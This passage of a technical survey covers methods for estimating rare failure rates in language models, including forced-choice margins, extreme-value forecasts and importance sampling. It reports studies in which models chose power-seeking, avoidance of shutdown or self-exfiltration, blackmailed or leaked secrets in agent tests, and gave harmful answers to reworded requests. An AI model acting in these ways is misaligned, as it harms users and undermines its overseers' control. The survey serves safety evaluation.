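A greedy model picks the misaligned option if $d$ is above zero and the aligned option if $d$ is below zero. It therefore picks the aligned option both at $d = -0.1$, where $p$ is 47.5%, and at $d = -3.9$, where $p$ is 2%. A trivial rewording could reverse the choice at $d = -0.1$, but it would take a much larger change at $d = -3.9$.

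The greedy model's failure rate depends on how much the margin varies over a set of alternative prompts, so the 2% does not measure it. Suppose the margins of many paraphrases follow a bell curve centred on −3.9. If the standard deviation is 1.3, the greedy model picks the misaligned option for about 1 paraphrase in 740. If the standard deviation is 0.65, the rate is about 1 in a billion.

There is some evidence that margins vary in an orderly way. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could protect a goal, such as keeping a hospital open, only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. In separate questions, they had the model compare the goals by importance and the harms by severity. The resulting importance and severity scales accounted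 for 56% of the variance in the margins of conflicts left out of the fit.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose the next token is the misaligned letter with a probability of 0.0002, the aligned letter with a probability of 0.0098, and something else with a probability of 0.99. The forced-choice figure leaves out everything else and rescales the two letters to add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.0002}{0.0002+0.0098} = 0.02 = 2\%.$$

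The unrestricted figure is 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The 2% measures how strongly the model favours each action when it must name one of the two. The 0.02% is how often its reply would begin with the misaligned letter if it could reply freely. Neither is the probability of a harmful reply, because the other 99% of replies could include refusals, requests for more information, and replies that choose the misaligned action in words.

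A second model might give the letters probabilities of 0.0198 and 0.9702. Its forced-choice figure is also 2%, but its unrestricted figure is 1.98%, 99 times the first model's. A tester who looks only at the forced-choice figure can't tell the two models apart.

Jaipersaud and Creager use the same arithmetic for whole responses. The share of responses that take the harmful action equals the share that choose either action, multiplied by the fraction of those that choose the harmful one. In the first example, this is 1% times 2%, or 0.02%. A low rate of harmful actions can therefore mean that the model refuses the harmful action, or only that it rarely chooses either action.

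Forcing a choice can hide what a model would normally do. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism in language models, the researchers offered models a selfish, a generous and a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time. The researchers then removed it to get results that differed between models, but those results show how models choose between two options that none of them picked in the pilot.

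### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used probabilities of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that don't appear in a small test. Their elicitation probability is the probability that a given query produces a given behaviour. When the behaviour is a failure and the model samples its output, this probability is called the query risk. In a forced-choice question, the elicitation probability is the probability the model assigns to the letter of the misaligned answer.

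A test can produce no failures even though some of its queries have elicitation probabilities of 0.01% and others 1%. The tester can use these differences to learn something about larger sets of queries that the harmless outputs don't show.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for $n$ future queries. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

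$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

A greedy model with two allowed answers outputs the misaligned letter exactly when that letter's probability is above 50%, so its failure rate is the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 50%.

The first experiments by Jones and colleagues concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, or one informative keyword within it, because the researchers could compute either probability without sampling. Angell and colleagues, who make similar forecasts from estimated query risks, object that a fixed sentence is only a hand-made proxy for harm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the same instructions worded differently.

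### Extending a line through the highest scores

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which spreads out the range between 0 and 1 so that it has no upper or lower limit. They then apply extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. Its probability of exceeding a high value $s$ is

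$$1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set its position and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $s$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls along a similar line as developers use more computing power. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

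The procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the elicitation probability of every query in the test and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share of queries above each from its rank. The third-highest of 1,000 scores, for example, corresponds to about 3 in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score there back into a probability.

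Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

(Jones and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $b$, which doesn't follow from the line they fit.)

### A forecast with numbers

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts. According to the fitted line, 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% ($10^{-4}$), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 0.1% ($10^{-3}$). Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by 3/4, from −4 to −3. Because the line is straight in the scores, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also multiplies the exponent by 3/4.

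| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast of the largest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

In the formula, $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ is about −22.4. For 100,000 prompts, the score is about −1.36, which converts back to 2.1%.

If this is a forced-choice question, a greedy model will still pick the aligned answer when the misaligned answer has a probability of 5.4%. The forecast line reaches 50%, the point where the model's choice would switch, only at about 100 billion prompts, so the forecast failure rate is about 1 in 100 billion.

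Small errors in the line have a large effect at that distance. If the 1-in-1,000 level were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%. The greedy model's forecast failure rate would rise about 260-fold, to about 1 in 380 million.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, using two Claude models and the versions of them from before chat training. When they forecast the worst-query risk of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were within that range.

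They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

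The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that such an error has little practical importance. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

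A smaller experiment sampled up to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Counting sampled responses is closer to what a developer wants to measure, but it takes much more computation.

The forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries to a cheap model or fewer queries to an expensive one. They identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

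### Power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration

The experiments on misaligned actions used forced-choice questions. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Each prompt told the model to act as an assistant in one of 21 fields, such as sales or medicine, and to use one of 15 tones. The question stayed fixed while the system prompt varied, so the failure rate describes how often the model fails across system prompts written by Claude, not across users' requests.

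| Kind of action | Misaligned option | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Gain more power or influence | 41 |
| Self-preservation | Avoid being taken offline | 33 |
| Self-exfiltration | Move its weights or important information elsewhere | 33 |

In one power-seeking question, the model had to choose between analysing a government agency's existing policies and writing new ones. Each prompt ended with the words "My answer is option (", so that the next token would almost certainly be a letter.

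Jones and colleagues plot the three kinds of action separately but give the errors only for all 107 questions together, so it is unclear whether the forecasts were as accurate for self-exfiltration as for power-seeking. For worst-query risk, the forecasts differed from the true probability by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, quotes these two figures. But the figures include questions on which some system prompt in the test had already raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. On those questions, the largest probability in a bigger set can't be more than twice as high, so a small error is not very impressive. On questions where no test prompt had exceeded 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was much smaller.

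Forecasts of the share of system prompts that make the misaligned answer the more probable one had an average error of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.10 for the bell curve. For a greedy model, this is the most important result because that share is its failure rate. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 11, which is still accurate enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

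### When the tail changes shape

The method assumes that the test and the later queries come from the same input distribution, so it doesn't account for distribution shift. It also assumes that the line through the top ten scores stays straight far beyond the largest of them. Anthropic's summary compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Such a prediction can fail in a real lake too, because many lakes have a layer in summer where the temperature drops abruptly.

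Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They point out that the line bends for several common distributions, including the bell curve. Even where the line is straight for most queries, the test may be too small to include a rare kind of query that produces the highest scores. A tester whose prompts include only the date failures from the earlier example would extend a line through those and miss the currency failures.

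Schwarzer and Niekum designed one of their experiments so that the forecast would usually be too low. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts ended in strings that a gradient-guided search had found to be effective. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one.

They also found underestimates on real prompts. They took prompts with a "toxic" label from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set was only about eight times the size. (They chose this example to illustrate a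 large error.)

This seems to conflict with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error in the top scores tends to push the forecast up, while leaving out a kind of query pushes it down. The queries in the original study probably varied less than real ones, because one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction.

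Schwarzer and Niekum tested a shift in the inputs by drawing the test set from the mildest kind of password attack and the later set from the other kinds. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that the line predicts its worst scores more accurately. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the training needs large sets of prompts like those the model will receive later, so it can't prepare the model for a kind of query nobody has thought of.

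### The order of the options

A model's answer can depend on the letter or position of an option as well as on its content. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a letter such as A from a preference for a position in the list, and reports that some models avoided option D. In *SCOPE*'s (2025) four-option tests, the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last.

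The order of the answer options can have very little effect on an average. *Stance Drift* (2026) reversed the order of the answers in a survey, and its overall measure moved only from 0.570 to 0.584. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used a test of social bias in which the model could answer or abstain. Using a single fixed order changed the overall share of abstentions by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet on 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the position of the options changed.

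Individual questions matter more for rare failures, because the forecast depends on the ten highest scores. Suppose the margin is −3.9 without letter bias, and the model's preference for A adds 2 to it when A is the misaligned option and subtracts 2 when B is. The forced-choice figure is then about 13% when the misaligned option is A and 0.3% when it is B. In both sample questions that Jones and colleagues print, the misaligned action is option A. If their other questions follow the same pattern, a preference for A would raise all the elicitation probabilities.

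Testers can ask each question with its options in every order and combine the results. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews the dispute over the causes of these effects, concludes that this is the only workable remedy when a tester can see only a model's text responses. Telling the model that the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias.

The result also depends on how the two versions are combined. In the example, averaging the two margins gives back the 2%, which estimates what the model would prefer without the letter bias. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 6.7%, which is the rate over both versions of the question if the model samples its answer from the two letters.

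### From a chosen letter to an action

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A forced-choice answer is closer to a stated preference, since nothing happens when the model picks a letter. Jones and colleagues warn that such an answer might not reflect what a model would do given a more open-ended prompt.

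Jaipersaud and Creager tested the connection directly. They inserted one of the two letters into the transcript as the model's answer, then told the model to act by calling one of two software tools. After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After the letter for refusing, it did so 3.4% of the time. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful action is therefore about

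$$0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

This predicts the action well when $w$ is large. If $w$ is 50%, the predicted rate of harmful actions is 51%. But if $w$ is 1 in 10,000, the predicted rate is still about 3.4%, which is 340 times $w$, and nearly all of it comes from runs in which the model first chose to refuse. The 3.4% is an average over all the conflicts, so the true rate could be lower for conflicts in which the model almost never picks the harmful letter. A tester interested in rare failures would have to measure the rate for those conflicts separately.

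The agreement was much weaker when the model had to do more than repeat its choice. Jaipersaud and Creager rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short stories and as tasks in a simulated office mailbox.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Story, choice between two letters | 37.5% |
| Story, one sentence describing its next action | 47.8% |
| Story, one tool call | 73.8% |
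| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful action stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with only the facts stated | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the facts left for the model to find | 2.8% |

The rate on the forced-choice question was about half the rate on the single tool call and more than 13 times the rate on the hardest mailbox task, so testers can't treat it as an upper or lower limit on the rate of harmful actions.

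The 2.8% is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. In roughly one in six of the remaining runs, it took the harmful action. A more capable model might find the facts, and so reach a decision, more often. These results come from a single model, and a language model judged the mailbox runs. Its labels agreed with a researcher's on 25 of 30 runs.

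Forced choices were more useful for ranking conflicts. Adding a story lowered the margin by about 7.5, enough to turn a forced-choice figure of 50% into about 0.05%. But conflicts with higher margins without a story also tended to have higher margins with one (rank correlation 0.69). A developer could use quick forced-choice questions to decide which conflicts to test in a full simulation, then measure the failure rate there.

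Other studies find differences between what models say and what they do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had conflicting goals and access to email. The same models had done well on ordinary tests of judgment. According to *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), many agents revealed a harmful aim only in the third to fifth turn of a task, so a question about their first step would not have detected it.

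A model's own reasoning can also affect which option it chooses. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents that moved around simple text worlds. The agents often represented the state of the world more reliably than their behaviour suggested. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision and forced the agent to act, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. For an agent that reasons before it acts, the probability of a letter at one point in the transcript therefore applies only to the reasoning already written. To estimate how often the agent would choose the misaligned option, a tester has to average over the reasoning the agent might write, which usually means sampling again.

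## Perturbing the model to make failures measurable

A forced choice works only when the failure is one of a few listed answers. Most serious failures can take many forms, so a tester has to let the model write whole answers and then judge them. For a fixed prompt, the tester estimates the query risk, which is the probability that a random answer is a failure.

If the query risk is 1 in 100,000, naive sampling needs about ten million answers to estimate it with a typical error of 10%, which is a lot of computing for one prompt. A targeted perturbation can greatly reduce that number. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it fails often, samples answers from the copy, and corrects the estimate for the alteration.

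### Reweighting each answer

The procedure has four steps.

1. Alter a copy of the model so that it fails more often on the prompt.
2. Sample answers from the copy and have a judge label each one as a failure or not.
3. For each failing answer, compute the probability that the original model would have written exactly that text, and divide it by the same probability for the copy. The result is the answer's weight.
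4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers sampled.

This is importance sampling over outputs instead of inputs, with the altered copy as the proposal. It avoids one difficulty of the input version, where nobody can calculate the probability of a real user's query. A language model gives the probability of any answer as a product of token probabilities, so the weight of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is also a product:

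$$w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $p$ is the original model, $q$ is the copy, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 runs, complies whenever it does, and refuses otherwise. The copy starts with "Sure" half the time, and the two models behave identically after the first word. Each compliant answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About half of the copy's answers are compliant, so the estimate comes to 1 in 10,000, the correct query risk.

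A tester can't infer the original's failure rate from the copy's 50% rate alone. Even if the original started with "Sure" only once in a trillion runs, a tester could build a copy that did so half the time. Only the weights, which would be 2 in a trillion in this case, would show how rarely the original fails.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues compared one greedy answer with 10,000 sampled answers to each of 313 harmful requests, and all five models looked much safer under greedy decoding. The requests came from a public benchmark and were not worded to get around a model's training. A small language model trained to score the answers gave each one 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and answers that scored at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

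| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

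Olmo gave no harmful answer to 82.1% of the requests, but its query risk on them may still be above zero. If 10,000 answers to one request are all harmless, the failure-free test bound shows with 95% confidence only that Olmo's query risk on that request is below about 3 in 10,000.

### Building the altered copy

An altered copy has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original. Angell and colleagues built a family of copies with three adjustable settings.

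- Steering shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour, and a number sets how far.
- Mixing averages the next-token probabilities of the steered model with those of the original.
- Switching lets the steered model write the first part of the answer and the original model write the rest.

More steering produces more failures, but it also makes the answers less like the ones the original would write. To choose the settings, the researchers used the cross-entropy method, which Kim and colleagues had applied to the names and numbers in mathematics problems. They sampled answers under many random settings, kept the harmful ones, and gave each a weight $w_i$ equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random settings. They then chose the settings $\phi$ that maximise

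$$\sum_i w_i\, C(y_i) \log q_\phi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This favours a copy that is likely to write the original's most probable harmful answers. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the requests, then applied them to the rest.

They then compared estimates from 1,000 of the altered copy's answers with the results of the 10,000 ordinary samples. The two mostly agreed, and overall the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling requires. They could estimate a query risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. For every model, the chosen settings gave a smaller error than any other steering strength they tried.

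The method also worked for less blatant failures. The researchers estimated how often Qwen and the larger Llama model flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal from an internet hoax. Estimates from the altered copies were at least as accurate as those from naive sampling at every sample size, and their advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

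This evidence covers query risks down to about 1 in 10,000. A request with one harmful answer in 10,000 has a 95% interval from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so ordinary sampling can hardly confirm an estimate at that level. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000. A request with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore has only about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, ordinary sampling has overestimated its risk at least tenfold. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and these have not been checked.

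### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues used these estimates to measure the effect of rewording requests. They had the language model Grok-3 reword each request 25 times, without telling it to make the requests more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, which left 309. The table shows the results for one of these, a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes.

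| Model | Query risk, original wording | Query risk, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The worst of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the researchers also sampled answers to the original and worst wordings of 100 requests. Across 100 answers to each wording, Llama gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst wordings. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. These samples came from the unaltered models, so they confirm that rewording a request can make harmful answers more likely.

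Some rewordings also changed the meaning of the request, so wording doesn't explain the whole effect. One original request asked for help using a payment dispute to trick a shop into giving a refund. The reworded version left out the trick and asked how to proceed legally, so a model that helps only with the reworded version may be responding appropriately.

The rewordings gave the researchers 7,725 queries in all, which they used to test predictions about new queries. They put 30% in an evaluation set and the rest in a "deployment" set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a higher risk is

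$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 2% of the evaluation queries have a risk above 10%, 100 new queries have an 87% chance of including at least one such query. The predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set.

The test was easy, though. The researchers describe a random split of the queries, and if they split individual queries, nearly every request would have had some rewordings in each set, so the new queries would have been variants of requests already in the evaluation. The formula also assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest one in the evaluation set. The extrapolation of Jones and colleagues can predict a higher risk, but it requires assuming a shape for the tail.

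### Why long answers are hard

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the error of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the copy's answers that fail, $N$ the number of answers, and $\mu$ the true query risk. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

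The first term is large when failures are still rare in the copy. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the copy has raised the probabilities of different failing answers. It is zero if the copy has multiplied them all by the same factor. With 1,000 answers, half of them failures, the typical error is about 3% if $\chi^2$ is 0 and about 45% if it is 99.

Long answers tend to make the weights uneven because each weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose that every answer from the copy is a failure and that the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the copy typically changes a token's probability by about 10%. An estimate with a typical error of 10% then takes about 170 samples for answers of 100 tokens and about 2.2 million for answers of 1,000 tokens. For answers of 10,000 tokens, it takes too many samples to be practical.

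Mixing doesn't solve this. If the original model contributes a share $\alpha$ of the probability at every token, each factor is at most $1/\alpha$, but the product over $T$ tokens can be as large as $1/\alpha^T$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100 tokens, that limit is about $10^{30}$. Switching helps more, because every factor after the switch equals 1. It suits failures that depend on how an answer begins, as refusals often do. Changing the first sentence would do little to make failure more likely for an agent that starts a task properly and goes wrong after several thousand tokens.

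Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but they didn't test either. The conversation formula multiplies the factors from every turn and requires a simulated user, so the result would also depend on how realistic that user was.

### Iterative unalignment

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to build their copies of the model, both to find a steering direction and to choose the settings. A tester may have no examples of a failure that happens once in a billion runs. Yang and colleagues instead use a method they call iterative unalignment, which trains the copy's weights using a score that can guide training before any failure has occurred.

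In each round, the copy writes a batch of answers, and a training step changes its weights to increase

$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{departure from the original model}.$$

The program measures the departure on every possible next token at each step of the answer, which discourages the copy from concentrating on a few failing answers. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during training, raising the penalty when the weights in a batch are too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. When training ends, the tester draws new answers and reweights them as before.

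The score doesn't have to match the failure criterion. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data. A score that rewards delete commands would also favour harmless attempts to delete data without the permissions, but the failure criterion would filter those out. A score that favoured only one way of deleting data would be worse, because the copy could stop using the others and the estimate would miss those failures.

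The tests used stand-ins for failures, in outputs of 10 to 50 tokens from GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. In most of them, the "failure" was the appearance of a particular word or word-piece. The researchers could calculate the true probability of such an event precisely by adding up the model's probability of producing the token at each step until it appeared, whether or not the sampler chose it. About a million ordinary runs gave a typical error of under 1% for an event with a probability of 4 in a billion. (A tester interested in a single token could use this shortcut and skip the altered copy.)

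For events in 50-token GPT-2 outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 samples from the trained copy were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Naive sampling needed about 92 million samples, roughly 84,000 times as many. Once the training of the copy is counted, the saving falls to about 950-fold.

Harder events gave smaller savings. The largest saving in computing time was 35-fold for three particular words in a given order and 11-fold for three words in any order. On the six of these ten events that were more common than 1 in 20,000, the method took more computing time than naive sampling, because training the copy used more time than it saved.

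The weights in a batch can be even when the copy misses some kinds of failure. The program computes weights only for answers that the copy writes, so its measure of evenness can look good when a large part of the failure probability is missing. This is a common problem with importance sampling, and here training can cause it by making the copy stop writing some failing answers.

### Selecting outputs instead of changing the model

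In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) leave the model as it is and change which of its outputs they keep. Their method comes from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules.

The program starts with an ordinary output, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of a score $\phi$. In the long run, it visits outputs in proportion to

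$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the bias. Dividing $p(y)$ by this gives a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$. The weight depends on the score alone, so it doesn't accumulate a factor for every token. But the constant of proportionality is unknown, and the program has to estimate it by combining runs at several strengths with some unbiased samples.

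Dorman and colleagues tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They estimated how often it would produce 100 tokens of text rated very hard to read by a formula based on word and sentence length. They generated about 400 million tokens with their method and, for comparison, the same number by naive sampling. Their method estimated probabilities for scores far more extreme than any naive sampling reached. For the most extreme scores, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they claim only that these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

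The samples also showed how the model failed. Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a name that began "Trurururu" and continued for the rest of the passage. The model gave these texts a high probability even though its training stories contained nothing like them.

This method uses only the model's outputs, so in principle it works on a company's closed model if the company lets testers restart an answer partway through. It also needs a score that changes gradually. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, Dorman and colleagues recommend building a smoother substitute score. With a poor substitute, the program would keep exploring harmless answers without getting closer to a failure.

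Yang and colleagues compared iterative unalignment with the method of Dorman and colleagues on five single-token events, giving the latter 1.38 times as much computing. Both methods came within 4% of the true probability for an event with a probability of about 6 in 10,000, and both were about 35% too low for one of about 1 in 90,000. On three rarer events, with probabilities down to about 1 in 70 million, iterative unalignment was within 36% of the true probability, while the method of Dorman and colleagues never produced the event and gave an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues ran that method with one fixed set of strengths instead of tuning them for each event, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

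| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations | Weights | Choice of outputs |
| What the tester needs | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | Model weights and a score that can guide training | Outputs and a gradually changing score |
| Behaviour tested | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts | Chosen words, profanity | Readability, probability of the text |
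| Rarest probabilities checked | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in a billion | Those within reach of 4.2 million ordinary samples |

Only Angell and colleagues tested failures that a developer would worry about, and only Yang and colleagues could check very small probabilities. Nobody has yet done both in one experiment, because getting a reliable reference value for a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in a billion would take far too many samples.

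### Errors by the judge

A judge that misses half of the harmful answers halves the estimated risk, which is a small error on the scale of these estimates. False alarms are more serious. Let $f$ be the probability that the judge labels a harmless answer as harmful. With a true risk of $\mu$ and no missed failures, the estimate approaches

$$\mu + (1-\mu)f.$$

If $\mu$ is 1 in a million and $f$ is 1 in 50,000, the result is 21 in a million, or 21 times $\mu$. More samples or a better copy would only bring the estimate closer to this wrong number. Comparing the estimate with 10,000 ordinary samples doesn't reveal the error if the same judge labels them.

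False alarms could also inflate the share of requests that seem to produce a harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. The results for Olmo suggest that the actual false-alarm rate was lower. If the judge were equally likely to make a mistake on every harmless answer, a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo's share above the observed 17.9%. A rate of 1 in 50,000 would cause false alarms on only about 18% of requests to the larger Llama model, so most of its 74.0% probably reflects harmful answers, unless its harmless answers are harder to judge.

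A careful reader might disagree with the judge about what counts as flattery. For example, the judge labelled as flattery an answer that told a user who disliked nine-to-five jobs that many people shared this opinion and that the limits of such schedules had become clearer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and warn that a capable misaligned model could write harmful answers that a judge wouldn't recognise. A tester can at least reread the failing answers with the largest weights, which contribute most to the estimate.

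### Perturbations without reweighting

Researchers also perturb models without calculating any weights. They look for a small change to the activations that makes the model fail:

$$\text{find } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ such that } C(M_\delta(x)) = 1.$$

Here $M_\delta$ is the model with its activations shifted by $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift allowed. Success shows that a shift of size at most $\varepsilon$ can make the model fail on the prompt $x$. It doesn't show how often the unshifted model fails, which could be 1 in 1,000 runs or never.

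Latent adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues cite as a way of reducing unwanted behaviour, uses perturbations like this. A program finds a shift that causes a failure, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite the shift. The method aims to remove failures that no tester has found an input for. Casper and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a defence against unforeseen failures, and Sheshadri and colleagues reported later that year that it made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviour. Neither claim is an estimate of a failure rate. In Redwood's experiments with ordinary adversarial training, failures became harder to find, but the measured failure rate on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Similarly, a larger $\varepsilon$ could mean that a model is more robust without showing how much rarer its failures have become.

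The shift may also produce activations that no real input could. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one set of activations, so nearly all other points in activation space correspond to no prompt. A shift may combine internal signals that never occur together on real inputs.

Reweighting avoids this problem when estimating query risk. The copy may compute its answer from impossible activations, but the answer is ordinary text, and the original model assigns it a probability by running normally. An answer that only the artificial shift could have produced will have a tiny probability under the original model, so it will add almost nothing to the estimate.

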